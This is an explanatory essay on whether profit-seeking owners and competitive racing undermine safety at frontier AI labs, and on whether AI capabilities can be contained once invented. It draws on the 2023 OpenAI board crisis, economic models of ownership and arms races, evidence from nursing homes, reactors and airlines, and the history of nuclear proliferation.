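# Do commercial owners undermine safety at frontier AI labs, and can AI capabilities be contained once invented?

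## The claims and the terms they use

OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a charity. Its founders wanted to build software that could do most paid work better than people can. They feared what such software might do, so they gave a nonprofit board control of the organization to ensure that the pursuit of profit would not determine how fast they developed it. In November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but within five days he had his job back and the board had lost control. On 22 November the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose gave his conclusion about these events in a column headed "A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now".

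Roose described two views of AI. In one, it is a powerful new tool that a careful company can make a great deal of money from, and in the other, it is something dangerous and poorly understood that its makers ought to hold back. He concluded that the money-making view had won with Altman's return, and pointed to the new board and to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, was the only director to keep his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Microsoft soon had a nonvoting observer's seat on the board. A Scientific American opinion piece, *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, reached much the same conclusion in harsher language, saying that the nonprofit still existed on paper but answered to the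 people with the money.

Two things are odd about Roose's account. First, the dismissal may have had little to do with safety. New Savanna's *The OpenAI Affair and the Nature of Business* (2023) transcribes part of a podcast conversation between Roose, the journalist Casey Newton and Roose's fellow columnist Ezra Klein. Klein said both sides had told him that AI safety was not behind the quarrel, which he had long doubted but now accepted. Second, Altman, who won, was not much of a capitalist in the ordinary sense. Vox Media reported that he had assured Congress he held no equity in OpenAI, so "belongs to the capitalists" can't mean that the man in charge owned the company.

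### Two replies

One reply to Roose is that OpenAI had been a business for years, as people had said well before his column. A February 2023 Vice headline, which survives in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Now Everything It Promised Not To Be*, called the company corporate, closed-source and for-profit. In Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, published while Altman still seemed bound for a job at Microsoft, the technology business writer Ben Thompson recalled having doubted the founders' motives early on. He had argued that Altman and Elon Musk headed organisations that stood to lose from Google's and Facebook's advantage in data, and that the nonprofit structure was a way of recruiting idealistic researchers. By 2023 he saw OpenAI following the usual path of a startup. Brian Merchant, writing for the AI Now Institute a year after the affair, called OpenAI a "densely corporatized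 undertaking" from the start, with seed money from technology billionaires, Amazon and venture capitalists.

These writers don't all make the same claim. Merchant and Thompson describe where the founders came from and what they wanted, while the Vice headline describes what the company had become. Vox adds the important qualification that OpenAI "basically became a business" while the nonprofit board kept full authority to change its course. On Vox's account, the company behaved commercially for years under a board that could have stopped it, and in November 2023 the board tried and failed.

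This reply mostly refutes the word "now" in Roose's claim. If commercial owners are bad for safety, learning that they arrived earlier than he supposed is no comfort. The reply is a stronger objection to the story that businessmen took over a safe institution in one long weekend. It also makes it hard to compare OpenAI before and after its capture, because the period before is hard to identify.

The other reply is that it hardly matters who owns OpenAI, because nobody can contain an AI capability once it is invented. Two pieces from the week of Altman's return come close to saying this. *OpenAI Was Never Going to Save Us From the Robot Apocalypse* (2023), published in New York magazine, argued that OpenAI's founders had counted on a lead large enough to work out safety measures before less scrupulous firms caught up. Once the power of large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT)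 was widely known, every big technology company invested heavily, and a firm whose board kept slowing it down would lose to its competitors. Only governments could set the pace, and they compete too. A country that slowed down would lose wealth and military standing, and it could not be sure that its rivals had also slowed down. The article acknowledged that humanity has given up other tempting technologies, such as human cloning and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. It replied that cloning offers a country little advantage at present, and that the evidence of harm from the chemicals was overwhelming, while the case against fast AI progress rested on something closer to science fiction.

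Klein made the point in his own column of 22 November, which the blogger Tony (2023) reprinted in full in *Ezra Klein on AI*. Klein wrote that the nonprofit board was supposed to be able to push the off button, "but there is no off ...". He argued that the for-profit side had shown it could reassemble itself elsewhere, in this case at Microsoft. Google, Meta, Anthropic (founded by former OpenAI staff) and others had built similar models and tied them to similar business plans. If American regulators cracked down, he added, Britain, China, Japan or some smaller country might invite the companies to move there.

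Neither writer went as far as the slogan. Klein thought things were on a good track if AI developed gradually enough for regulators to keep up, and the New York article favoured limits on particular uses, such as facial recognition. Both denied that one company's restraint could govern everyone else. That position is much weaker, and much easier to defend, than the claim that no one can contain any capability for any length of time.

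### What ownership covers

Roose's headline depends on the word "belongs", and companies can belong to people in several ways. In an ordinary corporation, the shareholders elect a board of directors, which oversees the managers. The directors owe their duties to the shareholders, who can vote them out or sue. A nonprofit may earn money and may control a company that sells things, but it has no shareholders or other owners to whom it could pay the profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that a nonprofit's directors owe their duties to the purposes of the charity, and that typically only the directors and the state's attorney general can go to court to enforce those duties.

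A public benefit corporation, or PBC, has shareholders and can pay them, but its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The directors' duty is weaker than it sounds because, as the Harvard chapter notes, courts defer heavily to their judgment about the balance, and the outsiders whose interests they weigh have no right to sue.

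In an ordinary corporation, a share normally carries both a claim on part of the company's profits and control rights, meaning the legal power to appoint directors, dismiss executives or stop a release. The two can be separated legally. At OpenAI, the outside investors accepted a cap on their returns and, as *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* recounts, agreed that the nonprofit's board would govern the business they were funding. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion and held 49 per cent of the for-profit company, but had no legal power to stop the board from dismissing Altman. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders instead have more control than their share of the company would normally give them. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* reports that at the end of 2023 the founders held 51.5 per cent of all votes through a special class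 of shares with ten votes each, although that whole class made up just under 7 per cent of the company's shares.

The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, quoted in Fortune (2023), said of OpenAI in November 2023 that the board had all the governance rights and the investors had none, "but they have the money". His remark points to a competitive pressure that is separate from claims on profits and control rights. A frontier lab, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, has to compete for money, staff and customers whatever its legal form.

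Compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, is the largest part of the reason. Julia Angwin, in *The Lesson of the OpenAI Drama May Not Be What You Think* (2023), gave OpenAI's estimate that training GPT-4 had cost $100 million, and pointed out that Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft held two-thirds of the cloud computing market. A lab without shareholders would still have to rent computing power and hire engineers whom richer firms also want. *Silicon Landlords*, published in The Nation, quotes an MIT Technology Review article that treated Microsoft's observer seat as a minor matter beside the leverage that the big technology companies already had.

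In practice the categories overlap. The Harvard chapter coins the word "superstakeholders" for groups such as employees with equity and suppliers who have also invested. They have a claim on future profits but few formal control rights, and they have power because the lab can't replace them. When more than 90 per cent of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, they used competition between employers to protect, among other things, their claim on profits. The directors who held the control rights gave way.

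Roose's headline was false as a statement about control rights on the day it appeared, because the nonprofit still stood at the top of the structure and its board could still, on paper, dismiss anyone. It was at least plausible as a statement about who can make a board back down. Each reading suggests a different remedy. If the problem is the claim on profits, a cap on returns might help. If it is control rights, someone without a financial stake could hold them. Neither remedy does much against competition, since a lab with both can still run out of money. The New York article looked to governments for this reason. Angwin asked whether the public should have an AI of its own. A writer from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, argued similarly in Fast Company Middle East's *This is the real lesson to take away from the OpenAI debacle* that "the capitalists won" was catchy but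 missed the need for public institutions that build the technology themselves.

It is also unclear whether the profit motive makes labs more or less safe. Thompson was more nervous than relieved that Altman held no equity, because he thought making money and answering to shareholders keep messianic impulses in check. On his view, a lab with ordinary owners might be less dangerous than one without them.

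### What containment covers

Training an AI model produces a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Most frontier labs keep the weights of their best models on computers they control and sell access, so customers can send requests and get answers without having a copy. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. Publication is close to irreversible because a developer can quickly cut off a customer's access to a model it hosts but can't recall files from thousands of strangers' machines.

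Containment here means keeping a capability from others, but people who debate whether it is possible often mean different things by it. Permanent containment would mean that nobody else ever acquires the capability. Delay means that others acquire it later than they otherwise would have. The natural way to measure delay is the lag, which is the number of months between a capability's first appearance and its appearance in another developer's model or in an open-weight model. Restricted access means that the developer chooses who may use the model, which might be a few hundred security firms or only its own staff. Klein's missing off switch is a separate issue because it concerns shutting down systems that are already running.

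A lab can restrict access to its model without delaying the spread of the capability for long. Even if it guards the weights perfectly and admits only customers it trusts, a competitor may train an equally capable model from scratch eight months later. The lab has then contained its model but not the capability. Evidence that secrets leak or that rivals catch up counts strongly against permanent containment, but it counts against delay only if rivals catch up quickly.

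### How the claims bear on one another

Suppose a lab trains a model that is very good at breaking into hospital computer systems, and its safety staff want to hold it back for six months while the hospitals repair their software. If a rival is going to release an equivalent in two weeks, the hospitals get two weeks, whether the lab belongs to a charity or to a hedge fund. According to the replaceability argument, one developer's restraint changes little because another will soon do the same thing. If the rival is a year behind, the hospitals could have their full six months, but whether they get them depends on who can overrule the safety staff and what that person would lose by waiting. The rival's lag limits what restraint can achieve, and the people who control the lab decide how much of that time to use. If permanent containment were possible, whether the capability stayed contained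 would depend entirely on those people.

So the containment reply rebuts Roose's worry only to the extent that lags are short, and even with no lag it rebuts only part of the worry. An owner in a hurry can still ship a badly tested product to its customers or guard its weights carelessly, and the people that product harms are no better off because a rival hurried too.

The lag also depends partly on what the labs do. A company that publishes its model weights eliminates the lag, and an early commercial success shows competitors what is possible and brings them investors. Commercial pressure can therefore contribute to the rapid spread that people cite as evidence that ownership makes no difference. Belief in the replaceability argument has a similar effect. If every lab releases because it expects the others to, the expectation comes true, even if each would have been willing to wait for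 the rest. Their ability to wait for one another depends partly on whether they can check that their rivals are waiting too. *OpenAI Was Never Going to Save Us From the Robot Apocalypse* argued that even governments would find it extremely hard to know that their rivals weren't carrying on in secret.

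## How profit and rivalry affect safety: theory and older industries

A lab might neglect safety because doing so makes money for its owners, or because a competitor would otherwise overtake it. Economists and philosophers have modelled each case separately. There is also some evidence from older industries, though most of it concerns owners rather than rivals.

### What owners leave out

In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed an explanation of why some businesses, such as hospitals and nursing homes, are nonprofits, even though nonprofits have no shareholders to push managers to keep costs down. According to his contract failure theory, the nonprofit form helps protect customers who can't tell whether they are getting what they paid for. Suppose a woman pays a nursing home to look after her father, who has dementia and can't tell her much about his care. She visits on Sundays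 and doesn't know how many staff work on Tuesday nights. An owner who cuts the night staff can keep the money. The managers of a nonprofit can cut the night staff too, but the law forbids them to pay out the savings as profit, so they have less reason to. On this view, as *Roles of Public, Private, and Nonprofit Enterprise in Human Services* puts it, the nonprofit form is a "crude but effective consumer protection device".

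Legal scholars returned to the theory after OpenAI announced in 2024 that it planned to become a for-profit company. *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) puts OpenAI, "for now", in the same class as most hospitals and universities, which get most of their income from sales rather than donations. But the theory only partly fits a frontier lab, because the person who needs protection is often not the customer. A programmer who gets good code from a model has no complaint, even if the same model helps someone else break into a hospital's computers. OpenAI's founders chose the nonprofit form to protect the public, who aren't a party to any sale.

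The ban on paying out profit also leaves other temptations in place. The managers of a nonprofit lab that saves $10 million on testing can't pocket the money, but they can spend it on more computing power to release their next model sooner. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026), an article in the American Business Law Journal, concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than other firms. It faults Hansmann's followers for comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain by cheating. A manager tempted to cheat weighs his own gain against what he could lose, so even a small gain may tempt him if he has little to lose.

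Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should provide a public service itself, such as running a prison, and when it should pay a company to do so. A contract can specify meals and hours of staff training, but it can't list every situation in which a guard may use force. The prison's owner decides whatever the contract leaves open, and Hart and colleagues see this power as the main thing that ownership confers.

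In their model, a manager can put effort into cutting costs or improving quality. Cutting costs harms quality in ways that break no contract. A manager who owns the prison can cut costs without anyone's consent and keep all the savings. If he wants more money for an improvement, he has to bargain with the government, and they split the gain equally. A publicly employed manager needs the government's consent for either kind of change and gets at most half of the net gain, or less if the government could replace him and keep using his ideas.

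Suppose, for example, that the manager puts effort e into cutting costs, and that this effort costs him e, saves 4√e and does harm worth 2√e, all in the same units of money. A private owner ignores the harm and maximises 4√e − e. He chooses e = 4, where a little more effort would save exactly what it costs him (2/√e = 1). Society also bears the harm, so the best choice for everyone together maximises 4√e − 2√e − e, which gives e = 1 (where 1/√e = 1). An irreplaceable public employee gets half of the savings minus the harm, which is √e, and bears the cost of his effort, so he chooses e = 0.25.

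| Who chooses | Effort | Savings | Harm to quality | Savings minus harm and effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Private owner | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Irreplaceable public employee | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |

By going from an effort of 1 to an effort of 4, the owner adds 1 to his own gain and 2 to the harm that other people suffer. He needn't be wicked to do this. Nobody charges him for the harm, so it doesn't come into his sums. (Hart and colleagues assume that the harm grows faster and faster as the cuts go deeper. The square root makes it grow more slowly and keeps the arithmetic short, but the three choices come out in the same order.)

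So far the example favours the state, because it leaves out improvements to quality. Suppose the manager can also put in effort i, at a cost of i, to produce an improvement worth 4√i. The owner and the irreplaceable employee each get half of that gain, so both choose i = 1, which adds 3 to each total. The public prison is still ahead, by 3.75 to 3. Now suppose the government could get half the value of the employee's ideas without him. He has less to bargain with, so he puts less effort into everything, and the public total falls to about 2.2. The private prison now does better, even though the damage from its owner's cost-cutting leaves society with no net benefit from it.

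Private ownership does well in this model when cost-cutting can't do much damage, or when invention matters a great deal and public employees have little incentive to invent. Hart and colleagues thought it suited rubbish collection. They thought it also suited weapons manufacture, because the buyer can write performance requirements into the contract. They opposed private prisons, above all maximum-security ones, though they admitted that the evidence was thin. In one comparison in Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries in fifteen months while two state prisons reported 21 and 51, but the prisons may have kept their records differently. In New Jersey, a company called ESMOR won the contract for an immigration detention centre partly by planning to pay its guards less, and some of the guards had previously guarded goods in warehouses. When the detainees rioted in June 1995, the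 guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

AI resembles weapons in that much of a model's value comes from invention, which private owners have strong reasons to pursue. But adequate safety testing, like the quality of a prison, is hard to define in a contract. Nobody can yet specify it for a frontier model as precisely as an army can specify the range of a missile, so a lab can drop two weeks of testing without breaking a contract. A nonprofit board with the power to refuse a release would have roughly the government's role in the economic model, because managers would need its approval. This helps only if the board can refuse and survive the consequences, which OpenAI's board could not do in November 2023.

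Hart and colleagues also considered an extreme case, a private company that owns a country's nuclear weapons under contract. If the government suspects a general of treason, it can dismiss him at once, but it would have to wait for a private owner to clearly breach the contract, and by then it might be too late. The same problem would arise with any AI system that could do great damage before anyone could show that its owner had broken a rule.

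All of this concerns ownership alone. Hart and colleagues separated it from competition, since a government could run several competing prisons and a private company could have no competitors. In their account, competition usually helps. If customers can judge quality and have many sellers to choose from, an owner who lowers quality must also lower his price. In the example above, he would have to charge 2√e less and would stop at the social optimum of e = 1. Hart and colleagues expected parents to judge schools well enough for this to work, but doubted that patients could do the same for hospitals.

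### When rivals race

Competition has the opposite effect in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models a race to build the first very powerful AI. The model draws each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and only that team's precautions affect the outcome. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

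The maximum μ determines how much skill counts compared with recklessness. If μ is 10, a team that drops every precaution makes up only a tenth of the gap between the most and the least capable. If μ is 0.5, the least capable team can beat the most capable one by being careless enough.

Each team assigns a value of 1 to building a successful AI itself and 0 to a disaster. It values another team's success at 1 minus what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, so a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own level of safety while the others keep theirs.

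The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. This sounds odd, but Armstrong and colleagues thought it close to the real position in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Say there are n teams, all choosing the same s, so that each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × enmity, because the AI works with probability s whoever builds it, and the team gains only the difference between its own success and somebody else's. On the other side, the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous by ε for nothing. The expected cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

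s × enmity / μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ / (n × enmity).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution.

When μ = 1 and enmity is 1, two teams each choose a safety level of s = 1/2, and the chance of a disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams each choose s = 1/5, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. The risk rises even though the teams are no greedier or less skilful, because each of the five is less likely to win as things stand and so has less to lose by making a win more dangerous.

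Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ still at 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
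| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every case, less enmity lowers the risk and more information raises it. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. A leader that knows its nearest rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, while one with a long lead can be careful. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, the weak teams take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are racing. At μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is about 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five.

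The model's result about information concerns how capable the teams are, so it gives no reason to keep outsiders from inspecting a lab's precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that teams could agree to be safer than they would be at equilibrium, but point out that secrecy makes such agreements harder to reach.

The model applies whether or not the labs seek a profit. Two charities, each convinced that the other would use a powerful AI badly, would take the same risks as two companies with the same enmity. Profit can still make the race worse by raising enmity. A shareholder in the losing lab may get nothing if the winner takes the whole market, whereas a researcher who wants a cure for cancer gets one whichever lab's AI finds it. An investor with shares in both labs has less reason to mind which of them wins. In this model, changing a lab's owner improves safety only if the new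 owner would mind losing the race less than the old one did.

The model is also very simple. It has one race with one winner, and the teams cannot learn from a small accident before the large one. Real labs release AI models repeatedly and sell them side by side. The 80 per cent figure follows from the model's inputs and is not a prediction about AI. The reasoning about incentives does carry over, but only if the prize goes to whoever finishes first. In the example from Hart and colleagues, competition worked because buyers could see that quality had fallen and pay less for it, whereas in the race the winner has the prize before anyone finds out whether the AI is safe.

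### Nursing homes, reactors and airlines

The best evidence on ownership comes from American nursing homes. Private equity firms, which buy companies with a lot of borrowed money and aim for high returns within a few years, owned under 1 per cent of skilled nursing facilities in 2005 and 9 per cent in 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021). *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) covers about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017, including 1,674 that private equity firms bought. It uses records of 4.2 million short-stay patients to compare those homes, before and after the purchase, with the others.

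The homes began to admit healthier patients after the purchase, which would hide any harm. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this using how far patients lived from the homes. People tend to choose a nursing home near where they live, and the researchers found no link between how ill patients were and how close they lived to a home owned by private equity. With this correction, going to such a home raised the chance of dying during the stay or in the next 90 days by 11 per cent of the average rate, compared with only about 2 per cent without it.

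The new owners also changed how the homes spent their money. Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3 per cent fewer hours per patient, and interest payments more than trebled. But the homes employed more registered nurses and seem to have kept up the quality of care for the sickest patients. Most of the extra deaths were among patients who had been at relatively low risk. This looks a lot like the model of Hart and colleagues, whom the researchers cite along with Hansmann. The patients are often confused, families find quality hard to judge, and the government pays three-quarters of the bill on average. The decline in quality came from homes that got an above-average share of their revenue from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people.

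Every home in the study was already for-profit, so the study compares owners who want high returns quickly with owners who are content with slower ones. It doesn't show that nonprofit homes are safer. Gupta and colleagues also warn that private equity firms don't choose their purchases at random, so the result may not hold for homes they haven't bought. Competition may also have protected patients from the owners. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, who found that private equity increased the availability of nurses where homes had many competitors and reduced it where they had few.

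In American nuclear power, by contrast, Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after utilities sold reactors to independent companies. Many states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs. The new owners had to sell at market prices, and critics expected them to save money on safety. The study compared the reactors that were sold with those that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales.

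Hausman found that unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation all fell at the reactors that the utilities had sold. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare, so the most cautious reading is that the sales did not harm safety and may have improved it. The reactors also ran more after the sales, which could have led to more accidents. Hausman cites Davis and Wolfram, who found that generation rose by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt hours a year.

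Hausman (2014) gave her explanation in a summary for a London School of Economics blog. A reactor costs a lot to build but little to run, so in a competitive market it earned a large profit every day it operated. An accident that shut it down cost its owner those profits as well as the repairs. The old utilities could recover their costs from customers, so they had less to lose from an outage. She thinks the new owners improved management and maintenance to keep the plants running, and that this made them safer.

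The reactors' owners and the price rules changed at the same time, so we can't tell from these data how much each contributed. The sellers were mostly companies with shareholders, so the sales mostly moved reactors from one for-profit owner to another. The evidence is strongest on how owners behave when a failure directly costs them money. Hausman adds that she couldn't measure the most important risk, a catastrophe, and had to assume that plants with fewer small incidents were also less likely to have a large one.

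In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) found that among 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986, those with lower profits had more accidents and incidents, particularly the smaller carriers. This is a correlation, and bad management might cause both low profits and accidents. But it fits the idea that a company short of cash puts off maintenance and training because the costs come before the benefits.

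A later study by Madsen, a researcher at BYU in Utah, complicates this. It covered 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to the university, they were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Every 10 per cent by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal was associated with a 7 per cent lower likelihood of an accident. Accidents were more likely at airlines close to their targets, where a small saving could decide whether they met them. Madsen didn't think that managers were consciously trading safety for the target. Both studies could be right, because they cover different periods and Rose looked at how profitable an airline was, while Madsen looked at how far it was from its goal. An airline might be at risk both when it is poor and when it has almost met its target.

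State-owned industries also have accidents. On 26 April 1986, a Soviet state-owned reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a test of its safety equipment. The operators had switched off some of the protective systems, and the design made the reactor unstable at low power. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* puts Chernobyl alongside Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American plant run by a private utility. Both accidents started with events inside the plant, and human error made both worse. The American reactor had a strong containment building and released little radiation. The Soviet reactor had no such building, although the state had no shareholders to satisfy and could have paid for one.

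Chernobyl shows that removing the owner's profit is not enough to make an organisation careful. Soviet managers had to meet production targets and please their superiors, and no independent regulator had the power to stop them. But one accident under each kind of ownership is too little evidence to judge whether states or companies are better at running reactors.

### When failures cost the owner money

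Profit seems to have helped safety at the nuclear plants because failures there were hard to hide and expensive for the owner. A reactor that breaks down stops earning immediately, and a regulator can keep it shut. At the nursing homes, slightly worse care on a given night went unnoticed, and the owner lost almost nothing when a patient died a month after leaving.

AI labs face both kinds of failure. If a chatbot is down for a day or gives wrong answers, customers notice and can move to a competitor, so the lab has good reason to fix those faults. But customers can't easily tell whether a lab guards its weights against theft or has checked that a model won't help someone make a weapon. The victims of such a failure may never have bought anything from the lab, and it might be impossible to trace the harm to a particular model. Commercial pressure could therefore make products more reliable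 without reducing the largest risks, and reliability would be a poor guide to those risks.

Hausman's explanation also depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and she warns that the result might not hold under weaker rules. No American agency licenses AI models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, so a lab that neglects safety doesn't face the same certain and immediate loss. She also warns that owners of plants close to closure may skip repairs because they have few future profits to protect. Her warning and Rose's results both suggest that a struggling lab could be more dangerous than a rich one, even if both have the same legal form. A lab that has promised investors a release by a certain date might resemble the airlines Madsen studied as they neared their targets.

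In principle, the law could make owners count the harm they do to strangers by making them pay for it. In the example from Hart and colleagues, an owner who had to pay 2√e in damages would choose e = 1. This works as long as the owner can pay. Shareholders in a limited company can lose only what they invested, and a company that owes more than it has goes bankrupt.

Suppose a lab worth $10 billion is about to release a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is only $100 million, because they can't lose more than the $10 billion the lab is worth. If a delay costing $1 billion would remove the danger, it would be worthwhile for society, at a fifth of the expected harm, but not for the shareholders, at ten times their expected loss. The threat of a lawsuit hardly changes this, because the victims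 can't collect money that the lab doesn't have, and a large enough disaster might leave no court to hear the case.

The Price-Anderson Act, a US federal law, limits what the nuclear industry has to pay after an accident. It required commercial plants to maintain about $660 million of cover when Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, examined its effect on safety incentives. Hausman sees limited liability as a clear reason why plant owners' own incentives are too weak and regulation is always necessary. Owners still spend money on safety. Lochbaum (2014), in *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)*, recalled that the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania started with two emergency diesel generators for each of its two reactors, and that its owner spent about $100 million, in 1990 dollars, on a fifth. The risk of losing a working reactor can be reason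 enough to buy a spare generator, even for an owner that would never have to pay for all the damage from a disaster.

Compulsory insurance would make labs pay, before any accident, some of the costs they would otherwise escape, and careless labs might pay higher premiums. But insurers would have to be able to tell which labs were careless, and they would need enough money to cover a catastrophe.

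A nonprofit has the same problem, because a charity with $10 billion can't pay $500 billion any more than a company can. It can appoint directors who care about the $5 billion of expected harm even though they will never have to pay for it, but those directors would still have to find the $1 billion that the delay costs. A very rich owner might have more reason to be careful than a small independent lab, since a court could take more from it, unless the owner had put the lab in a separate company to protect the rest of its money.

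## Which earlier technologies were contained, and how

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gave a careful version of the common claim that nobody can hold back a technology once it has been invented. His "technological completion conjecture" suggested that, unless research and development effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If they neglect one line of research, they will reach the same capability by an indirect route, or their instruments and understanding will improve until it takes very little effort to reach. Bostrom granted that the conjecture could be false, because some capability might be physically possible but too hard for anyone ever to reach, or people might never develop one that was within their reach.

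The conjecture sets no date, so no delay can refute it, and it doesn't specify who will have the capability. The American atomic test of July 1945 was enough to make it true of nuclear explosives, even if no other country had ever built a bomb. Bostrom added that having a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it. A person could accept the conjecture and still expect a handful of countries to keep a weapon from everyone else for a century.

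Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later ran Microsoft's AI division, argues in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave* (2025) that inventors quickly lose control of what they have made. For example, Thomas Edison meant his phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and he was horrified that most buyers wanted music. Suleyman uses "containment" to mean the ability to control, limit or close down a technology at any stage. Boston, in *The Coming Wave*, reports that Suleyman's book opens with a chapter called "Containment Is Not Possible". A review from Air University, the US Air Force's college, adds that he lists 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, all of which spread around the world.

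The phonograph is weak evidence, because nobody tried to keep it from music lovers. The list of 24 general-purpose technologies excludes any that governments managed to contain, because a technology counts as general-purpose only if people use it nearly everywhere. Suleyman doesn't think the difficulty of containment excuses anyone, and writes that decisions "at the source can still shape outcomes".

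In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace listed valuable technologies that people had slowed down because of worries about safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists who had learned to splice DNA agreed to pause their own experiments, then drew up rules that prohibited some of them. Some technologies are delayed even though nobody objects to them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

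Her list is also selective, and it includes fracking and genetically modified food, which are big industries in some countries. The list is good evidence that people can delay a valuable technology, sometimes by decades, but weaker evidence that they can do without one permanently.

### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had tested nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 unless negotiations succeeded. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists nine nuclear powers. South Africa also built a few bombs and then dismantled them.

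The main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb has been getting enriched uranium or plutonium, since producing either takes a large industrial plant. Iraq had spent years buying equipment when it was defeated in the 1991 Gulf War, and it still hadn't made enough for one bomb.

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that building a bomb also requires tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. If bomb designers retired without training successors, their skills would be lost when they died, and after perhaps two generations anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent it, even with the old diagrams. In that sense, they said, the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons.

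In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American laboratory at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that later destroyed Nagasaki. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the leader of the Soviet designers asked for 70 people but ended up needing many times that number. The designers repeated the American calculations and experiments, and had to learn for themselves how to cast large blocks of explosive that would detonate evenly. Even with Fuchs's information and Stalin's full support, the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original.

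Britain took five years to build an atomic bomb, even though it had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos. In 1944 its planners expected to need fewer than 400 staff for all their atomic research. By the start of 1952 they had over 5,000, more than 1,000 of them working on weapons. The British never found a way to stop the explosive charges from shrinking unevenly in their moulds, so they filled the gaps with PVC tape. According to American officials, Pakistan received a detailed bomb design from China and still needed several years to master it.

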